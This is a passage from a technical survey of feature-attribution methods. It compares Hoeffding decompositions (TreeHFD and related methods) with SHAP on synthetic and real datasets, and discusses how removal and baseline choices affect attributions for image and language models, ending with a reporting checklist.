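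His convergence theorem shows that, for a fixed trained ensemble, each estimated table converges to the exact table for that grid as the sample grows, provided the algorithm keeps interactions of every order the trees can contain. Another theorem bounds the error in each component relative to the true relationship that the model is trained to approximate. The bound is a multiple of the model's mean squared error plus a term for the variation of the density within cells. An inaccurate model's Hoeffding effects can therefore be estimated accurately and still be a poor guide to the true relationship.

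Correlated features often leave some cells empty because the grid is finer than the tree's leaves. TreeHFD fills each empty cell with the value of its largest non-empty neighbour, but empty cells can still leave the main effects undetermined, as the duplicated bits showed. If two columns are identical and a tree splits on only one of them, TreeHFD assigns no credit to the other for that tree. How credit is divided across the ensemble then reflects how often the trees happened to use each copy.

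### A test with known answers

Bénard tested the algorithm on the six-feature model from the section on SHAP, sin(2π·X1) + X1·X2 + X3·X4, with Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. He generated 5,000 noisy outcomes, trained 100 boosted trees on them with XGBoost, and decomposed the trees with TreeHFD and TreeSHAP. The table gives mean squared errors against the exact formulas, averaged over ten repetitions.

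| Method | Compared with | Main effect of X1 | Main effect of X2 | Main effect of X5 (unused) | Interaction of X1 and X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | Hoeffding effects | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Hoeffding effects | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.002 | 0.35 |
| TreeSHAP | Interventional SHAP | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.002 | 0.77 |
| TreeSHAP | Conditional SHAP | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

The exact Hoeffding main effect of X2 has a variance of 0.32, and the interaction has a variance of 0.45. A method that reported zero for both would have errors equal to these variances. TreeHFD's errors are 3% and 9% of these variances, while TreeSHAP's are 72% and 78%.

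These errors are measured against the formula that generated the data, so they include the trees' mistakes as well as those of the decomposition. More data reduces both for TreeHFD. Its total error across all components fell from 1.94 with 100 rows to 0.14 with 10,000. TreeSHAP's total error fell from 2.38 with 100 rows to 1.26 with 1,000, but was still 1.27 with 10,000, so TreeSHAP does not converge to the Hoeffding effects.

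TreeHFD was not very sensitive to tree depth, as long as the trees were deep enough to contain interactions. The summed error was 1.49 for trees with a single split, 0.34 at depth two and about 0.2 at depths four to six. Replacing the boosted trees with a random forest raised the error for the interaction of X3 and X4 from 0.04 to 0.29.

Bénard also trained an explainable boosting machine, an additive model with pairwise interactions built from small trees. Its curves were about as close to the Hoeffding effects as TreeHFD's, except that it gave small effects to the unused features X5 and X6. The combined error for X5 and X6 hardly changed between 10,000 rows (0.029) and 40,000 rows (0.025), whereas TreeHFD's fell from 0.002 to 0.0006. He concludes that the boosting machine does not converge to the Hoeffding effects. This is a fair criticism of the boosting machine as an estimate of the formula,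 but a correct explanation of the boosting machine itself should include X5 if it uses X5.

### Why TreeSHAP might land near the Hoeffding effects

TreeSHAP came closer to the Hoeffding effects than to either definition of SHAP for the main effects of X1, X3 and X4 and for both interactions, even though it is supposed to compute SHAP values. Bénard calls this surprising and leaves a theoretical explanation to future work.

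The finding does not extend to every component. For X2, TreeSHAP is closer to interventional SHAP, and for the unused X5 and X6, the Hoeffding and interventional effects are both zero, so the errors are the same. The comparison also includes differences in level, not just shape. The interventional main effect of X2 is a constant −0.5 and the interventional interaction averages 1, while Hoeffding effects always average zero. An estimate with the right shape but centred at zero would therefore have an error of 0.25 for the main effect and 1 for the interaction. Centring all the effects first would make the comparison fairer.

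The trees still allow an accurate estimate of interventional SHAP. The software package glex, which estimates this version of SHAP, had errors of 0.01 to 0.03 for the main effects of X1 to X4 and about 0.12 for the two interactions, so TreeSHAP must be computing something other than interventional SHAP.

The correlated AND example suggests what that might be. TreeSHAP computes its averages from the trees by following both branches of any split on an unknown feature and weighting each branch by the share of training data that went that way. For example, a tree might check X1 first and then, only if X1 = 1, check X2.

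- If we know only that X1 = 1, the algorithm follows that branch, where X2 is 1 for 80% of the data. The expected output is 0.8, as in conditional SHAP.
- If we know only that X2 = 1, it weights the two X1 branches equally, although X2 = 1 makes X1 = 1 more likely. The expected output is 0.5, as in interventional SHAP.

Subtracting the average output of 0.4 gives main effects of +0.4 for X1 = 1 and +0.1 for X2 = 1. A tree that checks X2 first gives +0.1 for X1 = 1 and +0.4 for X2 = 1. An ensemble with equal numbers of both trees averages these to +0.25 each, which equals the Hoeffding main effect.

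The match fails when X1 = 0, where TreeSHAP gives −0.4 for both trees and the Hoeffding effect is −0.25. So TreeSHAP appears to mix conditional and interventional averages in proportions that depend on the order of the splits. In the Gaussian model X1·X2, the Hoeffding-based attributions also lie between the two versions of SHAP. TreeSHAP and the Hoeffding-based attributions could therefore be close just because both lie in the same interval, and a calculation with two bits isn't enough to determine whether there is a deeper connection.

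### Nine real datasets

The exact Hoeffding effects are unknown for real data, so Bénard measured two properties of the decompositions on nine public datasets. One is the largest absolute correlation between an interaction and the main effect of one of its features, which is zero for exact Hoeffding effects. He counted only interactions with at least 1% of the output's variance, and a dash means no interaction met this threshold.

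The other measure is local variability. For each row, he took the ten rows with the closest values of one feature and computed the variance of that feature's main effect among them. He averaged these variances over rows, divided by the main effect's total variance, and then averaged the ratios over features.

| Dataset | Largest correlation: TreeHFD | Largest correlation: TreeSHAP | Local variability: TreeHFD | Local variability: TreeSHAP |
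|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| Airfoil | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 0.04 |
| Bike Sharing | 0.004 | 0.13 | 0.0003 | 0.1 |
| California Housing | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.0007 | 0.05 |
| Concrete | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Nutrition | 0.03 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Parkinson | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| Power Plant | – | 0.9 | 0.006 | 0.02 |
| Superconductivity | – | – | 0.007 | 0.2 |

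TreeHFD penalises these correlations directly, so its low values mainly confirm that the algorithm works as Bénard intended. TreeSHAP's values are more informative. Its correlations of 0.55, 0.85 and 0.9 suggest that it is not close to the Hoeffding effects, although Bénard reads the real data as further evidence that it is. In his plots, the two methods gave similar curves for Bike Sharing but quite different ones for Superconductivity.

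TreeHFD's curves are smoother than TreeSHAP's partly by design. TreeHFD leaves out interactions of three or more features, which results in an error of between 0.1% and 3% of the output's variance. SHAP values have to add up to the whole prediction, so TreeSHAP has to divide all interactions among the individual features. Ferrere and colleagues, in their paper on continuous features, attribute the noisy look of SHAP curves to this. The smoother curve is better for seeing the general shape of an effect, but the noise may contain real interactions that affect an individual prediction.

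On California Housing, the interaction between longitude and latitude accounts for 16% of the output's variance under TreeSHAP and 4% under TreeHFD. TreeHFD's main effect of longitude has a clear peak at the San Francisco Bay Area, which is barely visible in TreeSHAP's. TreeHFD's main effects also show lower prices in the north and east of the state, a pattern that TreeSHAP leaves in the interaction. Both methods decompose the same trained model, but TreeHFD shows more of the model's dependence on location in the separate curves for longitude and latitude.

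### Categorical features: a linear system

For categorical features, Ferrere and colleagues avoid trees and need only the model's outputs. They use the building blocks from the section on shared information, which are products of signs divided by probabilities. These satisfy hierarchical orthogonality when every combination of categories can occur. A feature with N categories gets N − 1 functions, each comparing one category with the last category.

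The components are then sums of these functions with unknown coefficients. To find the coefficients, one multiplies the model's output by each function and averages the product, which gives one linear equation per function.

For the AND of two fair bits with a correlation of 0.6, the function for X1 is +2 when X1 = 0 and −2 when X1 = 1, and likewise for X2. The function for the interaction is 1/0.4 = 2.5 when the bits agree and −1/0.1 = −10 when they differ. The constant is the average output, 0.4, and the other three coefficients satisfy

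4·c1 + 2.4·c2 = −0.8
2.4·c1 + 4·c2 = −0.8
25·c12 = 1

The solution is c1 = c2 = −0.125 and c12 = 0.04. Multiplying each coefficient by its function gives main effects of ±0.25 and an interaction of 0.1 or −0.4, the same values as in the section on hierarchical orthogonality. We can solve for c12 separately because the interaction is uncorrelated with both main effects, but c1 and c2 have to be solved together.

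The full system has one equation for each combination of categories. Ferrere and colleagues consider it practical to solve for up to roughly 10,000 combinations. A dataset with 1,728 combinations took half a second, and one with 12,960 took 54 seconds. The features in both datasets were independent, so all the definitions coincide, and the resulting Shapley values closely matched those of KernelSHAP, as expected. In a synthetic test that met TreeHFD's assumptions, the new method and TreeHFD also gave nearly identical Shapley values.

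Larger datasets never contain most of the possible combinations, so the method must again choose among redundant building blocks. It also has to stop early on these datasets. The table shows how much of a trained model's variance the main effects alone reproduce.

| Dataset | Features | R² from main effects alone |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 22 | about 1 |
| MNIST digits, black-and-white pixels | 784 | 0.54 |
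| Connect-4 | 42 | 0.45 |
| Dota2 matches | 113 | 0.36 |
| Poker Hand | 10 | 0.003 |

The poker result makes sense because a pair is two cards of equal rank, so one card alone gives almost no information about the hand. For the digits, Ferrere and colleagues decomposed a neural network's predicted probability that an image shows a 3. Adding interactions between nearby pixels raised R² to 0.86, with 10,000 functions and 15 minutes of computation.

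These figures should be interpreted with care because they come from fitting the main effects without any interactions. This gives the best additive approximation, which can differ from the Hoeffding main effects when there are three or more features. In the earlier three-bit example, every Hoeffding main effect is zero, but this fit would assign an effect to X1, which the model doesn't use, and have an R² of 0.81. A low R² is easier to interpret because no sum of one-feature functions can do better. The value of 0.003 therefore means that no additive function describes the poker model well on these data.

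A high R² may also mean that the model failed to learn interactions. In their earlier paper on binary features, Ferrere and colleagues trained boosted trees and a neural network to predict the brightness of variants of a fluorescent protein. Main effects reproduced the trees' predictions with an R² of 0.97, but the network's with an R² of only 0.72. The network predicted brightness better, however, with a score of 0.72 against 0.59 for the trees. The trees may have been easy to summarise because they had missed interactions in the protein.

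### Continuous features: a Riesz basis

A continuous feature has infinitely many values, so a finite table is no longer enough. Ferrere and colleagues replace the probabilities with densities and the signs with Legendre polynomials, starting with x and (3x² − 1)/2 (see the section on the reference measure).

With infinitely many functions, it is not enough that none of them is a finite combination of the others. A series could still have huge coefficients that almost cancel. Ferrere and colleagues rule this out by proving that their functions form a Riesz basis. This means that there are two positive constants, C_min and C_max, such that for any coefficients a with a finite sum of squares,

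C_min · (sum of a²) ≤ mean square of the resulting function ≤ C_max · (sum of a²)

Every model with finite variance then has exactly one set of coefficients, and the terms can be added in any order. A small change in the model changes the coefficients by only a limited amount. For an orthonormal basis, both constants equal 1.

The limit can be weak when features are strongly correlated. For two functions, each of a different feature, with mean 0, variance 1 and a positive correlation r, C_min is 1 − r, the same factor as in the uniqueness argument for two features. It approaches 0 as r approaches 1, so near-duplicate features can still make the effects very sensitive.

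To estimate the coefficients from data, the method works as follows:

1. Rescale every feature to lie between −1 and 1.
2. Estimate the density of each single feature and each pair, using low-degree polynomials, and raise any value below a small threshold to that threshold.
3. Build the functions for main effects and pairwise interactions from these densities.
4. Select the useful functions and fit their coefficients to the model's outputs by least squares.

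Because the method stops at pairs of features, it doesn't need the joint density of all the features. It decomposed a neural network on all 48,842 rows of a census dataset in 0.6 seconds.

Ferrere and colleagues applied the method to boosted trees, neural networks, explainable boosting machines and additive neural networks on six datasets. Using at most pairwise terms, it reproduced every model with an R² of at least 0.85. They conclude that low-order components capture most of the variation in these models.

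The missing variance is not evidence of higher-order interactions, because the method also falls short on models without them. On California Housing, it reproduced only 94% of the variance of an additive neural network and 89% for the explainable boosting machine, which has only pairwise interactions at most. It reproduced 86% for the boosted trees, so most of that shortfall could come from the estimation.

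### Agreement and accuracy

Ferrere and colleagues have repeatedly compared their results with SHAP and found that the two agree. In the paper on continuous features, they ranked the features of five datasets by the average size of their main effects and again by the average size of their SHAP values. The mean correlation between the two rankings was 0.91 with TreeSHAP, and 0.93 with KernelSHAP and with DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks.

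They note that this does not show that the methods agree on individual inputs or that any of them is accurate. Comparing rankings is a weak test because a ranking discards most of the differences between the definitions. In the Gaussian model X1·X2, the two features are equally important under all three definitions by symmetry, but the definitions still differ on whether X1 raised or lowered the output at the input (2, 0).

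One of their synthetic tests has a related weakness. Every method they tried closely followed the exact Hoeffding main effects, but the correlation between features was only about 0.17, so the definitions could not differ much. They report similar curves in another test with more strongly correlated features, but they compare the curves by eye and give no numerical errors.

The rank correlation was lowest on Bike Sharing, at 0.76. There, the day of the week received 1.5% of the total importance from main effects and 9.9% from TreeSHAP. Bénard's analysis of the same dataset suggests that the gap comes from the interaction between the day and the hour. People rent bicycles mostly in the morning and evening on working days, and mostly around midday at weekends. The day therefore affects the time of rentals more than their number, so most of its influence is in this interaction. SHAP values include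 a share of it and main effects don't, so both percentages can be right.

These papers also don't estimate how large the error is likely to be for a given amount of data. Bénard's theorem guarantees convergence but gives no rate. Ferrere and colleagues say their main limitation is the lack of a statistical analysis. When the density is unknown, the error in estimating it carries over into every component. It is an open question how the smoothness of the density and of the model jointly determine the total error.

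An analyst can at least check how much the effects vary between samples. Bénard split the Superconductivity data in half and fitted TreeHFD and an explainable boosting machine to each half. For the feature he plotted, TreeHFD gave nearly the same curve on both halves, while the boosting machine gave two different curves. This check can detect sampling noise but not an error that both halves share, such as an interaction the method leaves out.

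## Reading and reporting attributions for tabular, image and language models

Suppose the bank refuses the loan applicant and sends her attributions of −11 points for income and −7 for postcode. These are interventional SHAP values with last year's applicants as the reference. As before, the model's estimate averages 80% over last year's applicants, 66% when their incomes are all replaced with hers, 70% when their postcodes are, and 62% when both are.

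She may conclude that, compared with last year's applicants, her estimate is 18 points lower, and that interventional SHAP assigns 11 of those points to her income. She may not conclude that the bank refused her because of her income. That depends on the cut-off, which the attribution doesn't take into account:

- If the bank approves estimates above 65%, replacing either her income or her postcode with other applicants' values would, on average, be enough for approval.
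- If the cut-off is 68%, only replacing her income would be enough.
- If it is 75%, neither replacement would be enough.

If her postcode stayed the same but her income were replaced with other applicants' incomes, her estimate would average 70%, a rise of 8 points rather than 11. The 11 is the average of this 8 and the 14 points that income gets when it comes first.

Sarpong and Commey found three kinds of claim in published applied papers: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's attribution, and that the feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They say no standard method supports any of these claims without strong additional assumptions. This is slightly too strict for the first claim, because a program's inputs do cause its output. The table shows what each statement about the applicant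 would require.

| Statement | What it requires |
|---|---|
| "Her estimate is 18 points below the average." | The model and a stated reference population |
| "Her income accounts for 11 of those points." | Also a stated value function |
| "With a different income she would have been approved." | The cut-off, and a run of the model with the new inputs |
| "A pay rise would get her approved." | Also knowledge of what else a pay rise would change |
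| "Income matters more than postcode for repayment." | Data on repayment, and causal assumptions if "matters" means "affects" |

The fourth statement is especially risky when one input is calculated from another. Sarpong and Commey give the example of a credit model whose features include income and the ratio of debt to income. Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and owes $20,000, a ratio of 0.5. Interventional SHAP may combine her ratio with someone else's income of $80,000, which implies a debt of $40,000. If she earned $80,000 and still owed $20,000, her ratio would be 0.25.

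### Pixels and words

An analyst can study how the columns of a credit dataset depend on one another, but this is much harder for images and text. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10^94 possible texts of 20 words, and almost all of them are gibberish.

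The theorems that guarantee unique Hoeffding effects require limits on dependence that photographs and sentences are unlikely to satisfy. The effects can sometimes stay unique when some combinations of feature values are missing, but not when features share information. Shared information is common in language. For example, "Kong" almost always follows "Hong". In a collection of texts where the two words always appeared together, one could move credit freely between them. We therefore can't assume that main effects are unique for pixels or for tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model processes.

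Attribution software still returns one number per pixel or token because it relies on a further choice about what to put in place of the parts it treats as unknown.

### What it means to remove a word or a patch

We can measure how much "not" contributes to a model's output for "The film was not good" by removing the word, but each way of removing it gives a different result. If we delete it, the sentence becomes praise. If we replace it with a mask token, a model trained to fill gaps may consider both "not" and "very". If we replace it with a random word from another review, we might get "The film was popcorn good".

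| Method of removal | What the input is compared with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the token | A shorter text | The grammar and the positions of later words change |
| Insert a placeholder, such as a black patch or a mask token | A single baseline | The model may treat the placeholder as content |
| Block the model's access to the token or patch | An input with a gap | The model may not have learned to handle gaps |
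| Insert a random value, regardless of context | A distribution, as in interventional SHAP | Many of the combinations never occur |
| Insert a value that fits the context | A distribution, as in conditional SHAP | It requires a second model, and the context may restore what was removed |

Researchers disagree about whether a mask token is neutral. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" with a mask token in "He is a green hand" and holds that this removes the word's meaning without creating an unfamiliar kind of input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the narrower claim that the mask token comes to represent missing information in a diffusion language model, because the model learns by filling in masked tokens at every position. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token from the earlier ones,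 have no such token. The narrower claim seems right, since a placeholder can only be neutral if the model has learned to treat it that way.

Another option is to block the model's access to part of the input. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) stops the rest of the text from attending to a token, so the other tokens keep their positions. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) discards image patches, which is possible because vision transformers process an image as a set of separate patches. In its examples, the transformers still classified the images correctly, while ResNet-50, a convolutional network that needs a complete grid, misclassified images with masked regions.

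### How much the replacement matters

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained a vision transformer that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour, the prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An attribution method that blacks out patches could therefore report the irrelevant patches as evidence of a tumour.

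Sridhar and colleagues measure this distortion by how much the predicted class frequencies shift when random features are removed. They reduce it by adding a small linear layer to the model's outputs, without retraining the model. However, the attributions then describe the corrected model rather than the one doctors use. A shift of zero is also not always desirable. If 60% of scans show a tumour, the most accurate prediction for a scan with every patch removed is "tumour", so the class frequencies should shift from 60/40 to 100/0.

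In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) ran the largest recent comparison for language models, testing seven models on four English tasks. They scored tokens in two ways: by the model's attention to them, and by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each token. For each text, they kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other texts. They then checked whether the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than 50 random sets of the same size. The table shows how often the kept tokens did better.

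| Model, task and scoring method | Deletion | Sampled replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, same task, gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, whether one sentence follows from another, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |

The highlighted tokens are the same in both columns. For Llama on the first task, attention looks slightly better than the gradient with deletion but worse than chance with replacement. Changing the removal method moved the attention scores across Basu and Chakraborty's 55% threshold for positive evidence in five of the 28 combinations of model and task. With deletion, 18 of 56 set-ups did worse than random tokens, mostly those that used gradients.

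Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting the results of both deletion and sampled replacement, and treating agreement between them as strong evidence. Agreement helps, but both methods can produce unnatural text. Basu and Chakraborty say that sampled replacement keeps inputs close to the training data, yet in their example it produces "gorgeous a seductive an", which is hardly more natural than the result of deletion.

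Changing the replacement sometimes matters less. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) removed tokens by setting their embeddings, the numbers that represent them inside the model, to zero, then repeated the test with padding tokens. One of the paper's own methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and its ranking against competing methods did not change on the LLaMA and Qwen models. But both replacements are fixed placeholders, and a stable ranking of methods doesn't imply stable attributions for individual words. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) sensibly advises comparing methods in such tests only under identical replacements.

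### Baselines that disagree in sign

Integrated Gradients multiplies the model's average slope by each feature's distance from the baseline, so a feature that equals its baseline value always gets zero attribution. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that a black baseline gives black pixels no attribution, even if they make up the object in the picture. Similarly, if the baseline for blood sugar is zero, a blood sugar level of zero gets no attribution, although it would be fatal.

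Sarpong and Commey report that, for the same model and input, a zero baseline and a mean baseline can give attributions with opposite signs for most features. A linear model is enough to show why. If pixel i has weight w_i, value x_i and baseline value b_i, its attribution is

w_i · (x_i − b_i)

Suppose the pixel's weight is 1, its brightness is 0.3 and its average brightness is 0.5. Its attribution is +0.3 with a black baseline and −0.2 with the mean baseline. The sign changes for every pixel that is darker than its average but not black, so in a dark photograph it can change for most of the image. Neither correlation nor model error causes this. Heat maps often show absolute values, as those in the 2020 article do, which hides the change of sign.

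Sarpong and Commey consider this a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. Otherwise, the two maps show different comparisons, one of the photograph with a black image and the other with an average image.

For text, *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues, 2025) tested baselines made of zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens and the mean embedding. The aim was to find a baseline for which the model's output is close to zero, so that the attributions add up to the whole output. This makes the attributions easier to read, but it doesn't show that the baseline represents missing text. The baselines also kept the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text, which guarantees that these tokens get zero attribution.

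### Words that act together

Once the replacement rule is fixed, an analyst can keep or replace each token independently of the others. The Hoeffding decomposition over these keep-or-replace choices is therefore unique, even though the words themselves are strongly dependent. That dependence still affects how the model responds to each altered text, but the replacement rule determines how the calculation treats it.

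*ProxySPEX* (2025) decomposes language models' outputs over such switches. It finds that when several tokens interact, smaller groups of those tokens usually have effects too, and it uses this pattern to run the model fewer times. Its predecessor, *SPEX* (2025), reproduced language models' outputs on altered texts about 20% more faithfully than other methods across three datasets.

SPEX also gives an example of what single-word scores leave out, in which both words of a phrase such as "never fails" get positive scores. Suppose a sentiment score is 0 without either word, −1 with only "never", −1 with only "fails", and +1 with both. The two words have separate effects of −1 each and an interaction of +3. Shapley values split the interaction equally, so each word gets −1 + 1.5 = +0.5. These two positive scores don't show that either word alone makes the text more negative.

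The opposite case is redundancy, where either of two words is enough on its own. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) represents this with OR interactions, and uses AND interactions for words that work only together. It finds that a small number of these interactions closely reproduces a model's outputs on masked versions of a text. An OR interaction can arise because either word is sufficient evidence for the output, or because the model infers the missing word from the other, as it could with "Hong" and "Kong". Either way, removing one word at a time would make both seem unimportant.

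### Concepts in place of pixels

One can also build a model with fewer, more interpretable features. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image on named concepts, such as "markings and lanes for traffic", and then predicts its class from these scores alone. In *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026) calculate the scores with CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image. They train boosted trees on the scores and use TreeHFD to obtain a curve for each concept and class.

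They compared this with the usual linear model on three datasets of satellite and aerial images. They also added decoy concepts, made by mixing the scores of real concepts with noise. A decoy is correlated with useful concepts but adds no information. The table shows the results with about five concepts per class.

| Dataset | Accuracy: linear | Accuracy: Hoeffding | Decoys among selected concepts: linear | Decoys among selected concepts: Hoeffding |
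|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 83.0% | 86.4% | 50% | 0% |
| RESISC | 83.5% | 84.5% | 42% | 3.5% |
| xView | 90.6% | 94.2% | 59% | 0% |

With ten concepts per class, the linear model was slightly more accurate than the Hoeffding model on RESISC (88.3% against 87.5%), but 48% of its selected concepts were decoys, compared with 11% for the Hoeffding model. Correlated concepts can compensate for one another in a linear model, which allows irrelevant ones to be selected. On EuroSAT, streetlights and road signs increased the linear model's predicted probability that an image showed a sea or lake.

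The noise in the decoys makes this test easier, since an exact copy of a concept would leave the credit undetermined. Bénard and colleagues' uniqueness theorem also assumes that every combination of concept scores within the possible range can occur. Concepts for parts of a road tend to score high together, so some combinations may be extremely rare or absent, although Bénard and colleagues call the assumption mild. A concept's score may also carry information about the class that its name doesn't suggest, and they acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

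Even here, the sign of a contribution depends on the baseline. Bénard and colleagues shift each curve to zero at the lowest concept score in the training data, so a concept that favours a class never contributes negatively. For one image of a highway, "natural and organic growth patterns" contributes −4.70 to the highway score. The same concept contributes around −9 to that score for images of some other classes, such as forests, so the highway image gains about 4.3 points relative to them.

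### Attributing to independent groups

If an analyst groups features that depend on one another, so that the groups are independent, all three kinds of attribution give the same result for each group, as they do for independent features.

The earlier model X1·X2, with Gaussian features and a correlation of 0.5, shows the benefit of grouping correlated features. At the input (2, 0), the three methods' attributions to X1 differed, even in sign. But for each method, the attributions to X1 and X2 add up to −0.5, which is also the attribution to the pair as a group. If we add an independent feature X3 to the model's output, the pair still gets −0.5 and X3 gets its value minus its mean.

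The analyst should calculate the group's attribution directly instead of adding up its members' attributions, because interactions with other groups can make the two differ. In the audit example with the AND of A and B, conditional SHAP gave B and its copy C attributions that add up to 1/3 when it treated them as separate features. When it treats them as one group, they get 3/8, the same as B got without the copy.

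A group's attribution doesn't show how much each feature in the group contributed. The loan applicant's income and postcode form one group with an attribution of −18 points, which she already knew. Groups of pixels or words are also rarely independent of each other. Boats appear on water and cars on roads, so a fully independent group may have to contain the whole image. Grouping words into sentences reduces the dependence but doesn't remove it, so attribution methods may still give different results.

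### Reporting a range or separate parts

When independent groups would be too large to be useful, an analyst can calculate attributions for several plausible references and report the range. Suppose the attribution for an applicant's income is −11 points compared with all applicants, −15 compared with approved applicants and −3 compared with applicants from her region. The bank could report that her income lowers the estimate by 3 to 15 points, depending on the comparison. If the range included zero, the bank could not give a direction without naming a reference. Whoever picks the reference sample can shift the result, so the bank should also explain its choice. The range covers only the references tried, and each one requires more runs of the model, which takes a lot of computation for large language models.

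A different approach is to separate the effects that a single number combines. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2025), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions*, do this for a feature's importance across a whole dataset, which they measure by how much of the outcome's variance it can explain. For two features, they write

variance explained by both = X1 alone + X2 alone + interaction − dependence

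The interaction term is the variance that no sum of one-feature functions can explain. The dependence term measures how much the features' main effects overlap or offset each other. When it is negative, the two features together explain more than the sum of what they explain separately.

In their examples, a model predicts exam points from two yes/no features, each true of half the students. The features have a correlation of 0.5 in the first and third rows below. In the second row, the correlation is −0.5 because students who do their homework tend to skip the review session.

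| Points in the exam | X1 alone | X2 alone | Interaction | Effect of dependence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for homework, 4 for studying | 9 | 9 | 0 | −6 | 12 |
| 4 for homework, 2 for the review session | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.75 | 3 |
| 7 for homework or studying or both, otherwise −1 | 9 | 9 | +3 | −6 | 15 |

The review session adds two points to the score of everyone who attends. But attendance alone explains none of the variation in scores, because students who attend are less likely to have done their homework, which cancels the benefit on average.

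If the contributions of interaction and dependence are not separated, they can cancel each other out. König and colleagues construct one dataset with independent features and no interaction, and another with a correlation of 0.5 and a strong interaction. In both, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. In the second dataset, the interaction adds 26% of the variance and the dependence removes the same amount.

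In a dataset of 6,496 wines, citric acidity was one of the best predictors of quality on its own, but leaving it out barely reduced a model's accuracy because it shared most of its information with volatile acidity. Residual sugar mattered mainly in combination with density. Sugar makes wine denser, but the two have opposite effects on predicted quality, so the model needs both features to distinguish their effects.

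The parts need careful reading too. In the first exam example, the variance of 9 that homework explains "alone" includes what homework reveals about studying. Homework would explain only 4 if the features were independent. The method describes relationships in the data, not how a particular model uses its inputs, and it can't explain an individual refusal. It compares two groups of features at a time and requires three additional model fits for each comparison.

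It does, however, work for exact copies. If X1 and X2 are the same feature and each explains a variance of 1, together they also explain 1, so the dependence term must be 1. This determines the size of the overlap, although the credit each feature gets within the additive model is still undetermined.

### A checklist for reports

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that anyone who publishes an attribution should report. The table shows these items for their example, a credit model that predicts default.

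| Item | Entry for the credit model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | Boosted trees, probability of default for one applicant |
| Definition of the features | 14 columns of the dataset |
| Reference | 1,000 samples from the training data |
| Value function | Interventional |
| Path or sampling method | TreeSHAP's exact calculation |
| Axioms satisfied | Efficiency, symmetry, dummy, additivity and three others |
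| Approximation error | None |
| Sanity check | Attributions change almost completely when the model's parameters are random |
| Test of accuracy or stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| Known problems | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the changes in output caused by perturbing the inputs. Like the language model tests above, it depends on the kind of perturbation, so the report also has to state which kind was used, in this case Gaussian noise.

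The list takes little effort to complete, and most of the disagreements in this section would be easier to understand if researchers used it. Some of the example's entries could be better. For instance, the calculation may be exact for those 1,000 samples, but another 1,000 would give slightly different attributions, so the approximation error isn't zero if the reference is meant to represent all the training data.

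The last entry also includes the claim that interventional SHAP gives too little credit to the joint effect of income and the debt ratio. Correlation alone doesn't imply this, since interventional SHAP recovers the curves of an additive model. It would be more useful to report the attribution for income and the debt ratio as a group, and how much their separate attributions change under a different value function.
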